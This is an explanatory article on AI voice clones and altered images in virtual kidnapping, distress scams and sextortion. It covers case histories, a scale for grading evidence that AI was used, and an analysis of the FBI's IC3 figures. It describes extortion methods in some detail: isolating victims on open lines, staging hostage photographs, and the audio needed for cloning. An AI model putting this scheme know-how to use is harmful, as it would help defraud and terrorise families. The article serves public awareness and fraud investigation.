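# AI-generated fake evidence in extortion and virtual kidnapping

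## How extortion with faked evidence works

In extortion with faked evidence, a criminal backs a ransom demand or blackmail threat with false evidence, such as a recording of a child crying for help or a nude image of someone who never posed for one. Criminals ran such schemes for decades with actors, props and bluff. In the 2020s they also gained access to synthetic media, meaning audio, images or video that artificial intelligence (AI) generates or alters.

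In a virtual kidnapping, the extortioner demands ransom for someone who has not been abducted. Daniel Gartland, a crisis negotiator with the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), called it an "extortion-by-deception scheme" in Milwaukee Magazine's *‘Virtual Kidnapping’ Is a Newer Crime on the FBI’s Radar*. The call resembles a real kidnapper's, and the family believes a stranger is holding their relative, who is usually going about an ordinary day, unaware of the call.

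A distress scam exploits the same affection without a kidnapping threat. The target hears from someone who appears to be a grandchild or other relative in urgent need of money, for bail or after an accident. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public, and its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) places distress scams under confidence and romance fraud, separate from extortion. In the report, extortion may involve threats of physical harm, criminal prosecution or public exposure.

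Sextortion is blackmail that threatens to release sexual images, real or fabricated, unless the victim pays or sends more images. According to the FBI, it most often starts when victims believe they are talking to someone their own age who wants a relationship, or to someone offering something valuable. The threats begin once the extortioner has a picture. In other cases, the first message is a threat from a stranger who claims to have a revealing image.

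Extortion schemes that use faked evidence differ in whom they deceive and in what fact would expose the lie. In a virtual kidnapping, the parent is the one deceived, and needs to find out where the child is to expose the lie. A person threatened with a fabricated nude already knows it is fake, but fears that other people will believe it is real.

| Scheme | What the extortioner threatens | Who believes something false |
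|---|---|---|
| Virtual kidnapping | Injury or death of the supposed hostage | The family, about where the relative is |
| Virtual kidnapping with a coerced student | Arrest, deportation or harm to relatives (told to the student); harm to the student (told to the family) | The student and the family, who hear different stories |
| Distress scam | Nothing | The family, about who is calling and why |
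| Sextortion with real images | Release of the images | Often the victim, earlier, about who was on the other end |
| Sextortion with fabricated images | Release of the images | Anyone who receives the images and takes them for real |

### The parts of a scheme

These extortion schemes share five parts: a threat, supposed proof, isolation of the victim from anyone who could give advice, a deadline, and a payment that is hard to reverse. *Texas Woman Sentenced in Virtual Kidnapping Extortion Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, describes a Houston case that has all five and predates AI voice tools. Callers in Mexico phoned parents in Texas, California and Idaho, claimed to have kidnapped a child, and threatened to injure, rape or murder the child if the call ended.

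As proof of the kidnapping, parents heard a gasping voice call out "mom" or "dad". Many answered with their child's name, which the callers then used as though they had known it all along. The callers kept parents on speakerphone for hours while they drove to banks and money-transfer counters, and threatened retaliation if they reported the crime. The open line isolated parents and hurried them, since the supposed kidnapper was listening even when they paused to think. Parents paid through Western Union or MoneyGram, or left cash at a spot in Houston. Afterwards the callers told them to phone their child, or to wait somewhere the child would never appear. One couple, sent to a middle school, couldn't find their son and searched nearby dumpsters for his body.

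Extortioners also make these demands by text message. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (2025) describes extortioners who send a photograph or video as proof of life, meaning evidence that a hostage is alive and in their hands. They demand money immediately and sometimes send the picture with a timed-message feature, both of which leave the family little time to inspect it.

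In sextortion, the extortioner does not need to keep victims on the phone to isolate them. The FBI observes that shame, fear and confusion often keep victims from asking for help. The extortioner can publish the material at any moment, which pressures victims to act quickly. The extortioner may demand money, gift cards or more sexual images, which nobody can reliably retrieve once the victim has sent them.

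### Crying strangers and prison phones

Virtual kidnapping predates the software now associated with it. The private intelligence firm Stratfor, quoted in ATTN:'s *What to Do If You Get a Call*, said it had long been common in Mexico, Brazil, Taiwan and the Philippines when few people in the United States or Europe had encountered it. US police had known of it for at least two decades by 2017, according to an FBI account in ABC30's *FBI warns Californians to not fall for a female caller*. For most of that time it stayed within Mexico and the US border states, and callers targeted particular people, such as doctors, or looked for Spanish speakers.

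That changed in 2015, when the calls began coming in English. FBI agent Erik Arbuthnot, who led the investigation, told ABC30 that the criminals had also stopped choosing individual victims and instead picked a city and called hundreds of numbers until somebody believed them. In *We Have Your Daughter*, the journalist Kushner (2022) traced part of the change to a prison in Mexico City, where an inmate named Ismael Brito Ramirez spoke English with an American accent and had smuggled phones. The woman convicted in Houston was his girlfriend, and US prosecutors later charged him with conspiracy to commit extortion, wire fraud and money laundering. Arbuthnot estimated that about 100 calls failed for each one that succeeded, and inmates suited the work because they had whole days to keep calling.

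The evidence behind these calls was crude. Arbuthnot told Kushner that the criminals asked a young woman they knew to act out a kidnapping, recorded her pleas, and played the same recording to everyone. KQED's *As Mexico Phone Kidnapping Scam Grows, FBI Launches 'Operation Hang Up'* describes a Los Angeles woman, whom it calls Sara, who heard a woman screaming and tried to calm her. Sara then said the name of one of her own daughters, which supplied the identity that the recording lacked.

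A New Jersey software engineer whom Kushner calls Richard Mendelstein took such a call in July 2021. He was a cautious man who said he questioned everything. When his wife asked how he knew their daughter had been kidnapped, he said he had spoken to her. His wife then called the daughter, who answered from her university, safe. But the caller had forbidden Mendelstein to take other calls, and he drove on and wired $4,000 to Mexico City before he read a friend's text telling him the truth. The proof was poor and his family had already disproved it, but he was too isolated to find out before he paid.

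Some callers made the supposed hostage truly hard to reach. In a case that Arbuthnot described to Kushner, a man claiming to speak for the Sinaloa cartel rang a Californian couple in their Tijuana hotel room. He sent the husband out to buy a prepaid phone and throw away his own, and he got the wife to move to another hotel without her phone. Each came to believe that the cartel held the other, though nobody ever touched either of them. Each then rang the other's family for ransom, and several relatives paid. The scheme ended after nearly eight hours, when two FBI agents came to the wife's door.

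### Students who stage their own hostage photographs

In the best-documented variant, criminals persuade a student living abroad to disappear and fake their own proof of life. Most of the known victims are Chinese. The NSW Police Force in Sydney described the sequence in a Chinese-language warning, *就“虚拟绑架”事件有所增加 新州警方向中国学生发出预警* (2020), after eight cases in seven months. A Mandarin speaker phones the student, claiming to represent the Chinese embassy, a consulate or the police. The caller says that someone has stolen the student's identity or that the student is implicated in a crime in China, and that only a payment will prevent arrest or deportation. The conversation moves to an encrypted app. When the student's own money runs out, or sometimes sooner, the caller tells the student to break off contact with family and friends and fake a kidnapping.

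BBC's *Chinese students in Australia targeted in virtual kidnapping scam* (2020) describes a father who had already paid more than A$2 million when he received a video of his daughter, bound and gagged in a place he did not recognise. He rang the Sydney police, who found her unharmed in a hotel room after an hour's search. The Australian Federal Police, in a warning that Study International covered, stressed that the criminals pressure the student and the family at once, so the student obeys to protect the family while the family pays to free the student.

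Kai Zhuang, a 17-year-old exchange student from China, went missing from his host family's home in Riverdale, Utah, in late December 2023. His parents had received a photograph that seemed to show him as a hostage and had sent $80,000 to bank accounts in China, according to CNN's *Missing exchange student found cold and scared*. The criminals already controlled him on 20 December, when police in Provo came across him trying to camp and took him back to Riverdale, but he told nobody. Police used his bank and phone records to find him on 31 December in a tent in the mountains near Brigham City, with little food and several phones. He asked to call his family to make sure they were safe. He had believed that they were under threat, police said in Associated Press' *Chinese family pays $80,000 in Utah ‘cyber kidnapping’ case* (2024), but it was not yet clear how the criminals had convinced him.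 The FBI told Riverdale police that in similar cases the criminals watch students over video calls.

Despite the name, a student in a "virtual" kidnapping can be in real danger. Zhuang was alone in a tent in a Utah winter. The University of New South Wales said in its *Scam warning* that some students who believed they had joined the Chinese police received "missions" that could include assaulting a target or helping to hold another person captive. There may then be a real captive, guarded by a student who is a victim of the same fraud.

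Criminals still use staged photographs even though image generators are now cheap. In June 2026 police rescued a 21-year-old mainland Chinese student who had flown from Hong Kong to Thailand on the criminals' instructions. Lo (2026) reported in *Scammers posing as police dupe 42 mainland students in Hong Kong* that she had attended anti-scam courses at her university. Thai police gave the details at a press conference, which the Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻, 2026) covered in *21岁中国女留学生遭心理操控，诈骗父亲130万元*. Her father had already sent HK$1.4 million, believing it was proof of funds for her studies. In Bangkok she bought rope, straps, a knife, body paint and red lipstick, painted injuries on herself and photographed the result. A stranger then sent her father pictures of her tied up and demanded HK$3 million. Hotel cameras showed that no kidnapper had entered or left her room, and police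 found her uninjured. The photographs were all real pictures of her, so a search for signs of AI would have found none.

### What the tools make, and from what

A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. Software learns the voice from recordings and then speaks whatever the user types. Accounts differ on how much recording it needs. A 2023 explainer in The Conversation said that cloning takes lots of audio and that more examples give a better copy. The AMBER Advocate, a publication for people who work on child-abduction alerts in the United States, says a few seconds of speech from social media posts are enough. The difference is partly due to the quality of the copy, and the tools have improved since 2023. An extortioner also doesn't need a very good copy, because the listener hears only a few panicked words over a phone line and is too frightened to compare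 the voice with the real one.

In the virtual kidnappings behind the FBI's 2025 warning, criminals took photographs from social media or other public sites and altered them to look like proof of life. The altered images often contained mistakes, such as a missing scar or tattoo, or incorrect body proportions. Such errors are to be expected when software fills in details that the original photograph doesn't show.

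Face replacement uses pictures of one person's face to put it on another person's body in an existing image or video. Video can also be generated live. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) lists real-time video chats with supposed executives or police officers among the criminal uses of generative AI, so a moving face on a call is weaker evidence of identity than it used to be.

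A nudify tool turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude by keeping the real face and making up the body. The original pictures don't need to be intimate, and they are easy to get. Victims described in the FBI's *Malicious Actors Manipulating Photos and Videos to Create Explicit Content* had posted them on social media, sent them when asked, or appeared on a video chat that the other party recorded.

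### What AI changes in the scheme

AI has most clearly changed the proof that extortioners offer. A generic scream worked only if the listener had a child, could not account for the child at that moment, and supplied the child's name. With a clone of the right voice, the listener no longer has to supply the name. An altered photograph saves the extortioner even more work. A convincing picture of a particular hostage used to require that person's cooperation, and the criminals who targeted students spent days or weeks manipulating them to get it. With an editing tool, they can start from a public profile without ever contacting the supposed hostage.

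How AI affects targeting is less certain. The FBI warned in 2024 that generative AI reduces the time and effort criminals spend on each target, lets them write to more people, and removes the language errors that used to reveal foreign senders. The last change matters because the crime once depended on finding a prisoner with good English. However, the warning contains no cases or counts, and a personalised call still takes more work than a random one. According to WeLiveSecurity, a site run by the security company ESET, the caller must find a family, pick the child, learn when the child will be away, and collect a recording of the child's voice. The inmates in Mexico City skipped all of these steps. WeLiveSecurity also suggests that AI could search for the people most likely to pay, as advertisers do, but does not claim that criminals have done this. AI will most likely make personalised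 schemes easy enough to run alongside random ones, which will still take less work.

Unless he was bluffing, a sextortionist used to need a real intimate image of the victim, which he usually got by posing as a romantic interest until the victim sent one. People who had never sent anyone such an image had little to fear. AI removes the need for a real image. By April 2023 the FBI was seeing more victims who reported threats over fakes made from their ordinary posts and video chats. The extortioners typically demanded money, gift cards or real sexual images. An extortioner who uses a fake to get real images no longer needs the fake.

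AI tools help much less with the rest of the scheme. Callers still keep a parent on the line, forbid other calls and tell the parent which money-transfer counter to use, as they did in 2015.

### Where extortion ends and impersonation begins

Many frauds use the same tools without threatening anyone. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a company's chief executive or a supplier to redirect a payment, and the FBI notes that the criminal can use a cloned voice to make the request. The employee who sends the money believes the instruction is normal. In a July 2026 alert, the FBI described criminals who impersonate its staff, partly with AI-generated videos, to defraud people who have already lost money to a scam. That scheme works by making victims feel safe. Checking the caller's identity is enough to stop either fraud, but a parent who doubts a kidnapper's story still has to find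 out whether the child is all right.

The distress scam is close to extortion, but the caller doesn't threaten the target, who pays out of fear for a relative. A call from a fake police officer can become extortion partway through. Lo reported that a 22-year-old student in Hong Kong paid HK$8.21 million to a man posing as a mainland officer, who accused the student of links to a fraud case and demanded the money as proof of his innocence. The caller used no hostage or staged photograph, but an accusation from a supposed police officer carries an obvious threat of prosecution. The FBI defines government impersonation as posing as an official to "collect or extort money", which covers calls with and without extortion. Because IC3 gives each complaint only one crime type, its statistics could count such a call as impersonation or extortion, but not both.

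## Deciding whether AI was used in a reported case

Most public accounts of AI kidnapping calls rely on victims, who can usually tell the police what the caller threatened and how much he wanted but can seldom know whether software made the voice they heard. Whether AI was used matters to investigators deciding which devices and company records to ask for, and to anyone citing a case as proof that criminals clone voices. It matters much less to a parent during the call, who has to locate the child either way.

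### A scale for the evidence

Evidence that a criminal used AI comes in four grades, from strongest to weakest:

1. The person who made the material confesses to using AI, or police find the files on a seized device.
2. An expert analyses a saved recording, photograph or video and concludes that software made or altered it.
3. The victim has saved the material, but no expert has analysed it.
4. Nothing remains except the victim's memory of what they heard or saw.

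A seized device is the best evidence of whether AI was used because it can hold material missing from the finished fake, such as the original photographs, earlier attempts and messages about how to make it. A confession is as good if it covers how the fake was made, but someone can admit to inventing a kidnapping without explaining how they made the picture.

Experts who analyse a saved file have less evidence to work with. They often get a copy that a phone line or messaging app has compressed, and they can mistake a genuine recording for a fake or the reverse. A file that nobody has analysed proves little, but unlike a memory of what someone saw or heard, it can be examined later. The family can also compare a picture with photographs they trust, which can reveal the missing scars and tattoos described in the FBI's 2025 warning.

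A police officer's opinion is graded by the material the officer examined, because it is only as reliable as that material. If a detective suspects AI because of what a family described, the evidence is still the family's memory.

### Calls that only the victim heard

In June 2023, Jennifer DeStefano, an Arizona mother, told a US Senate subcommittee about a call she had answered that January from an unknown number. She heard what she took to be her 15-year-old daughter sobbing and saying "Mom, I messed up". A man then threatened to drug and rape the girl and leave her in Mexico. He demanded $1 million, then $50,000 in cash, and wanted DeStefano to get into a van with a bag over her head. According to The Independent's *Mother testifies about fearing her daughter was kidnapped after AI voice scam*, another woman reached DeStefano's husband, and the daughter was safe with him. DeStefano didn't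 believe the girl was safe until she spoke to her, because she was "very sure of her voice and very sure of her cries".

DeStefano's certainty is the only published evidence that the voice was cloned. Neither The Independent nor Courthouse News, which also covered the hearing, mentions a recording or any analysis of the call. The police told her that the call was a prank, that no crime had taken place and that they could do nothing.

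In *Modern Scams*, his testimony to the Senate's aging committee, the Philadelphia lawyer Gary Schildhorn (2023) explained how he had reached his conclusion about a distress scam from February 2020. His son seemed to be on the phone, crying, hurt and under arrest after hitting a pregnant woman's car. A supposed public defender called next, and a supposed court clerk confirmed the story. The fake defender wanted $9,000 through payment kiosks that turned out to be for bitcoin. On the way to the bank, Schildhorn called his daughter-in-law, and a few minutes later his son appeared on a video call, unhurt.

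Schildhorn told the senators he had no doubt about the voice, which had "the exact cadence" of his son's speech. He wondered how the criminals had got it and said cloning was "the only conclusion I can come up with". He did not mention a recording. The Philadelphia police declined to get involved because he had lost no money, and the FBI told him the callers used untraceable phones.

The DeStefano and Schildhorn cases are at the bottom of the scale partly because neither target paid. The police they approached saw nothing to pursue without a loss, so nobody collected the evidence that could have ranked either case higher.

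*No One Believes She Was Victim Of An AI Clone Scam*, a post on Frank on Fraud, a blog for people who work against fraud, describes an Illinois mother whom strangers doubted even though she had paid the scammer. In her account, which she posted on Reddit, she ignored several calls before answering one and hearing her daughter crying and apologising about an accident. A man said he had taken the daughter away because she had photographed something illegal at the scene. He kept the mother driving for hours, had her send money by MoneyGram from a Walmart, and then sent her to a series of false pick-up points.

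Two details persuaded the mother that the voice was a clone of her daughter's and that the caller had studied the family. The caller let her speak to the daughter two or three times, and the voice answered her. He also seemed to know where both of them were. The answers rule out a single recorded scream like the one the Mexican callers played to everyone, but a young woman in the room with the caller could also have given them. His apparent knowledge of their locations is weak evidence because he was telling the mother where to drive.

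German police described a similar call more cautiously. In July 2026, a caller posing as a doctor told an 80-year-old woman in Kühlungsborn, on the Baltic coast, that her granddaughter had caused a fatal accident and needed €30,000 in bail. A woman posing as the victim's daughter then took over the call. The victim set out with the money, but on the way she met her grandson, who called the police. Rostock police said the voice resembled the real daughter's so closely that the victim at first believed the story, but they did not mention AI. Notebookcheck's *The cloned voice on the phone* says that nobody knows or checked whether the caller used a voice clone.

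### From resemblance to "clone"

Journalists and databases are often less careful than the Rostock police. In a July 2025 case in Ujjain, India, a man whom Free Press Journal calls Lalit told police that a voice on a video call was "similar" to his son's. In its next sentence, the newspaper wrote that the criminal was "cloning his son's voice". Lalit borrowed and sent 10,000 rupees before ringing his son, who had been at work in a hotel all morning. The newspaper changed a similar voice to a cloned one on the basis of a father's description of a call that had frightened him for two hours.

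Courthouse News took the same step in its coverage of DeStefano's testimony. After telling her story, it stated as fact that the voice was "a convincing clone, generated by artificial intelligence".

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that gathers AI incidents from press reports. OECD's *AI-Generated Voice Used in Scam Call to Defraud Elderly Woman in Germany* (2025) records a call in Lichtenfels in which criminals posing as a woman's daughter claimed the daughter had caused a fatal accident and demanded €45,000. According to the entry, the case is listed because the press article "explicitly states" that the criminals faked the voices with AI. The entry's summary is itself AI-generated and, according to a disclaimer on the page, does not represent the OECD's official views.

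A news story, a hearing report and a database entry about the same case may all rest on one person's recollection. Before counting the case, it is worth tracing the claim to whoever first made it and asking what that person heard or saw, and what evidence they kept.

### The missing boy in Indore

Indian police came closer to a finding in a case from Indore, where criminals exploited a real disappearance. On 2 February 2026, a tenth-grade student left for a coaching class after his father scolded him and did not come home. His parents posted his photograph and a phone number on social media. According to Free Press Journal's *Indore News* (2026), they received a video call from a UK number the next day. A man with a partly hidden face made stabbing gestures with a knife, and a boy who looked like their son appeared to be his captive. The parents paid 102,000 rupees. Their son had gone to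 a temple, which they learned after he contacted a friend.

Newspapers differ on how firmly the police blamed AI. Free Press Journal reported that the police believed the criminals "may" have used deepfake technology, meaning software that puts a real person into scenes that never happened. *Deepfake video call scam in Indore tricks family into fake kidnapping panic* (2026), Times of Ahmedabad's repost of an Indian Express report, reported that the police had "strong reasons to believe" it. The officer in charge, Rajesh Dandotiya, supported this with a general point about the technology, that criminals can now alter such videos convincingly. The reports also differ on when the call came and which temple the boy visited.

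The suspicion is still better founded than in the voice cases, because the parents saw a face and the family had just published a photograph that the criminals could have used. The son denied that anyone had threatened him, so if the face was his, somebody fabricated the scene. The parents may instead have mistaken a similar-looking boy on a small screen for their son after searching for him for a day. A saved copy of the call could show which happened, but neither newspaper mentions one, so the case stays at the bottom of the scale, with the police suspicion noted.

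Investigators learned more about the money than about the video. Free Press Journal's *Indore DeepFake Scam* (2026) reported that the caller had used a virtual private network, which hides where a connection comes from, to display the UK number. The SIM card came from the state of Haryana, and someone had withdrawn the ransom from a cash machine in Bihar. Police suspected that a local person had passed the boy's details to a gang. By 27 February they were still gathering bank records to identify the callers, so they had no suspect's phone or computer to search.

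The FBI had already warned in a December 2025 alert that scammers may send false information to people who post about a missing relative. These families are easy targets because they have published a photograph, already fear the worst, and can't call the missing person to disprove the story. The alert names no family or case, so outsiders can't assess the evidence behind it.

### Sons accused of staging their own kidnappings

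The strongest evidence comes from two Indian cases in which police accuse the supposed hostage of making the pictures himself. In August 2026 a cloth merchant whose 16-year-old son was in Gorakhpur received a WhatsApp image of the boy with blood on his face and tape over his mouth. The sender demanded 100,000 rupees and threatened to kill the boy. When the father said he couldn't transfer the money, the sender asked for 200,000 in cash. The father went to the police, who traced the phone and found the boy comfortable in a friend's house.

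Police say that the student had lost nearly 300,000 rupees in online games, and that he and his girlfriend in Delhi made the image with AI. NDTV's *UP Teen Loses Rs 3 Lakh In Online Games* reports that a senior officer, Dinesh Kumar Puri, said the student had confessed to fabricating the kidnapping story to pay his gaming debts. The police were well placed to find out how the image was made, because they had questioned the student and his father had received it. But Puri's account of the confession doesn't mention AI, so the public evidence that AI was used is the separate police description of how the student made the picture.

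A case from Surat two months earlier shows why the difference matters. NDTV reported that a 36-year-old businessman, deep in debt after losing at least 5 million rupees on the stock market, admitted that nobody had kidnapped him and that he had made the ransom messages and hostage video himself. He had filmed the video with a camera in Godhra, and the police had him re-enact the filming. His admission was much like the Gorakhpur student's, but he had not used an image generator.

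The October 2026 case has better evidence on whether AI was used. *Индиец инсценировал похищение с помощью ИИ для выкупа*, from the Russian news agency Arkhangelsk-Info (2026), relays a Times of India report about a 22-year-old IT worker. His family received photographs and videos of his apparent torture, with a ransom demand to make it stop. In one clip he seemed to get an injection and then writhe in pain, and other pictures showed him in hospital. Police followed his route through several cities on about 200 security cameras and detained him in Rishikesh, in northern India. A check of the phone and messages showed that he had staged the kidnapping and that AI had produced all the torture material. Police believe he wanted to repay friends. The Russian account mentions no confession, so the grade depends on the phone evidence and on a police finding that Arkhangelsk-Info got secondhand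 from the Times of India.

In both AI cases, police found the suspect when they found the hostage. But in Indore, learning where the missing boy had been did not help police find the people who had called his parents. Strong evidence will therefore be more common in family hoaxes even if strangers use AI just as often, and a collection of well-proven cases will overstate how often the crime is committed within families.

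The hoaxes also don't settle the dispute about strangers and cloned voices. A young man who fakes his own kidnapping can photograph himself, so he doesn't need AI to obtain a likeness. He does need to look injured, which the student in Bangkok managed with body paint and lipstick. The two cases show that people with no evident criminal organisation behind them can make hostage pictures convincing enough that their families go to the police.

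| Case | What the family received | Basis for the claim about AI | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schildhorn, February 2020 | Voice of a crying son | Father's inference from the cadence | Memory alone |
| DeStefano, January 2023 | Voice of a sobbing daughter | Mother's certainty about the voice | Memory alone |
| Illinois mother | Voice that answered her | Mother's belief | Memory alone |
| Ujjain, July 2025 | Voice "similar" to a son's | Newspaper's wording | Memory alone |
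| Kühlungsborn, July 2026 | Voice like a daughter's | None: police did not suggest AI | Memory alone |
| Indore, February 2026 | Video call showing a captive boy | Police suspicion | Memory alone |
| Gorakhpur, August 2026 | Picture of an injured son | Police statement | Confession to the hoax, with AI on the police's word |
| IT worker, October 2026 | Pictures and videos of torture | Police check of phone and messages | Files on a device, reported second-hand |

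No case in the table has a published expert analysis of the sound or picture itself.

### The argument over cloned voices

Sceptics accept that the calls happen but question whether AI was used. The online thread *Are scammers using AI voice cloning to fake kidnappings?* (2023) opened with a complaint that news reports only repeated victims' claims about how the voice sounded. The poster wondered whether even the US Federal Trade Commission, which had warned the public about cloned voices, had its own evidence or was following the news. To the poster, it seemed like a lot of trouble to find recordings of a particular child and make software imitate that child in terror, when any frightened child's voice would do. Some commenters replied that cloning was easy. Another reminded them that the question was whether it had happened, and nobody posted a formal answer.

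The moderators of Reddit's scam forum made the same argument against the Illinois mother's account. They wrote that there was "no evidence, in this or any previous similar posts" of machine-generated calls. They argued that phone lines carry a narrow range of sound, which makes many people sound alike, and that strong emotion leads listeners to misidentify a voice. Other users added that live cloning wasn't good enough yet and that the gang had probably used a girl who already worked for it.

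In the older kidnapping calls, some parents mistook the Mexican callers' stock recording for their own child, which supports the point about emotion. Experience with crime offers little protection against this mistake. Sabine Coenen-Kolberg had worked for the police in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia for 22 years when a phone call from a crying young woman woke her at 3:30 a.m. "I was sure it was my daughter," she said in Polizei NRW's *Cashing in by phone call*. She shouted at her husband, a retired police officer, when he hung up on the callers. Her daughter was asleep at home. The article doesn't suggest that the callers used AI.

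Mass calling also selects for victims who are certain they heard their own child. Suppose a stock recording convinces one parent in 100, close to the FBI's estimate for the Mexican calls. A gang that reaches 1,000 parents will then leave ten who are convinced, and the 990 who hung up will seldom appear in the news. Selection also explains some coincidences that look like careful targeting. Parents whose children are at home don't fall for the call, so the victims are parents whose children are away, like DeStefano, whose daughter was at a skiing race.

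American prosecutors have shown that callers can deceive victims by acting. The US Department of Justice described call centres in the Dominican Republic where an "opener" phoned elderly Americans and pretended to be a grandchild who had been in an accident. A "closer" then rang as the grandchild's lawyer and asked for money. According to Newswav's *Scammers accused of stealing $5 million from hundreds of seniors*, the script sometimes had openers introduce themselves as "your oldest grandson", which left the victim to supply a name. The Department of Justice later announced that operators of the scheme had pleaded guilty. In a second case, the department alleged that callers had impersonated relatives of hundreds of older people. These scams involved a relative in distress rather than a hostage, but the impersonation is the same as in virtual kidnapping. Schildhorn's call followed a similar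 pattern, with a crying relative first and a lawyer soon after.

The reply to the sceptics starts with the tools, which can now fake a voice in a live conversation. Frank on Fraud pointed to commercial services that clone a voice from a few seconds of audio and can hold a conversation. It also quoted a commenter who claimed to work in fraud prevention and said that criminals type their answers and have the cloned voice speak them almost at once. Notebookcheck gives measurements for voice conversion, in which software changes the sound of a person's voice as they speak but keeps the intonation, breathing and sobs. The company Koe AI timed three conversion methods on an ordinary desktop computer and found delays of about 20, 98 and 190 milliseconds. A mobile call already adds 100 to 200 milliseconds, so a listener would not notice the delay from the fastest method.

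The amount of recorded speech needed to clone a voice is a bigger obstacle, though it is shrinking. The common claim that three seconds are enough comes partly from a January 2023 Microsoft Research system, which its developers tested on clean audiobook and studio recordings. Notebookcheck estimates that a clone needs ten to sixty seconds of clean, connected speech to stay convincing for a whole phone call. Faking a hostage who speaks only a few broken phrases takes less, and the caller can prepare those phrases in advance without live cloning.

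These facts refute the claim that the technology isn't ready. They also show that a gang can use both an actor and AI. Voice conversion needs somebody to do the crying, so a gang that adopts it still uses an actor, and the software makes her sound like a particular child. The sceptics' argument about cost still holds, though less strongly, because a targeted call takes more work than a random one even if the software is cheap.

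The fact that criminals can clone voices with AI does not show that they did so in a given case, and German agencies differ in how much they claim. *Deepfakes und Voicecloning* (2026), from CSBW, the cybersecurity agency of the state of Baden-Württemberg, says that criminals search social networks for audio clips to use in scams that impersonate grandchildren. The Federal Criminal Police Office told the news agency dpa only that imitating a grandchild's voice was "possible even without deep technical knowledge". Notebookcheck describes three frauds in Bavaria on one afternoon in April 2026, in which the callers negotiated freely in Russian with elderly Russian speakers, and infers that the callers were human. That inference no longer holds, because AI voice systems can also converse in Russian. Even a human caller could have used voice conversion.

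Sceptics are right that the victims' sincere certainty does not prove AI was used in the well-known voice cases, since actors have produced the same certainty for years. But they go too far when they conclude that these calls are never AI. Almost nobody recorded the calls, so we would expect to lack proof whether or not the callers used clones. The likelihood of a clone depends partly on the date of the call. Schildhorn's came nearly three years before Microsoft's three-second system, so the voice that opened the call was much more likely a person's than a clone. For a call in 2026, if the relative's voice is publicly available, a clone is a serious possibility that cannot be confirmed or ruled out from the victim's memory.

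### Details that help when nobody recorded the call

The victim's memory of who first said the relative's name is more useful to an investigator than the victim's opinion of the voice. If the caller said it first, he had researched the family or bought information about it, which makes a targeted voice clone more plausible. If the victim called out the name first, as many of the parents in the Houston case did, the caller needed no preparation.

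How much the voice said and whether it responded are also useful clues. A few sobbed phrases could come from a stock recording, an actor or a voice clone prepared in advance. A relevant answer to an unexpected question must have come from an actor, with or without voice-changing software, or from an AI system that can converse. A correct answer to a private question suggests that the caller had inside information, which voice tools don't supply.

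Investigators can then look for recordings that a criminal could have used to clone the relative's voice. Cloning would have been easy if the relative appears in hours of public video and much harder if there are no known recordings, though a criminal could have recorded the relative on an earlier call. Reports from other families may be the most useful evidence. If several families kept recordings of calls from the same gang and the same sobbing voice appears in each, the caller was not imitating any of their relatives.

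## Estimating how often it happens

The closest thing to an official count of AI in extortion comes from complaints to the FBI's IC3. Its 2025 annual report was the first to give figures for AI, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). It lists 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of $893 million. Only 1,764 of them, with losses of $2.9 million, appear under extortion.

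IC3 uses the label "AI-related" loosely, for complaints in which the information "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". A complaint would qualify if a mother wrote that the voice must have been a clone, and apparently also if she wrote only that she wondered whether it was. Nobody has to find a file or analyse a recording first. The total is therefore money lost in cases where the complaint mentions AI, although KTVU described it as money lost to "AI-related scams".

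### The share of extortion complaints that mention AI

| Crime type | Complaints | Mentioning AI | Share | Losses | Losses where AI is mentioned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% | $20.9 billion | $893.3 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | $8.6 billion | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% | $122.5 million | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
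| Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | $929.3 million | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | 0.8% | $797.9 million | $7.1 million | 0.9% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses and extortion for 0.3%, so the $893 million figure is a poor guide to faked kidnappings and blackmail. Losses averaged about $40,000 per AI-related complaint. Extortion complaints averaged about $1,670 when they mentioned AI and $1,370 when they did not.

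That $300 difference is weak evidence that AI makes extortion more profitable, because it adds up to about $527,000 over 1,764 complaints, which a few large payments could explain. Dollar losses also miss much of the harm, because some extortioners demand sexual images instead of money. IC3 labelled 214 AI-related complaints as crimes against children, a category that covers more than extortion, and their combined losses were only $9,866.

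The 2.0% share may be slightly low because the crime types in both tables don't account for every complaint. IC3 gives each complaint one crime type, but the types in the AI table add up to 13,496 complaints, 8,868 short of the total. Those in the main table add up to 768,452 of 1,008,597 complaints. If the missing complaints in both tables had the same mix of crimes as the listed ones, about 2.5% of extortion complaints would mention AI.

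Virtual kidnapping has no crime type of its own, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 1,764 complaints were about it. IC3 received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion, so sextortion probably makes up most of the extortion category. Some relevant cases will also fall under other categories, such as government impersonation.

There is no earlier AI figure for comparison, but the extortion totals give some idea of the trend. Complaints rose from 48,223 in 2023 to 86,415 in 2024, then by only 3% in 2025, while losses fell by 14%. If AI has caused a wave of successful extortion, it was not large enough to raise total reported losses in 2025.

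### The $5 million figure for distress scams

The FBI separately reports that victims of distress scams claimed losses of "over $5 million" in 2025. The wording doesn't establish that these losses involved voice cloning, although the figure appears in the chapter on AI, just after a description of criminals cloning a relative's voice. The same paragraph puts losses from confidence and romance scams "with a likely AI-nexus" at over $19 million, but the sentence about distress scams has no such qualification.

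The $5 million is more than a quarter of that $19 million if it covers only AI-related cases, but the AI part could be much smaller if it covers all distress scams. The 2024 figures make the second reading somewhat more likely. CyberScoop reported that emergency scams aimed at older people, such as fake calls from grandchildren, led to 357 complaints and $2.7 million in losses that year, when the FBI had no AI label. If the $5 million covers only AI-related cases, they cost nearly twice as much in 2025 as all those scams did in 2024. That is possible, but the simpler explanation is that the FBI again counted every distress scam.

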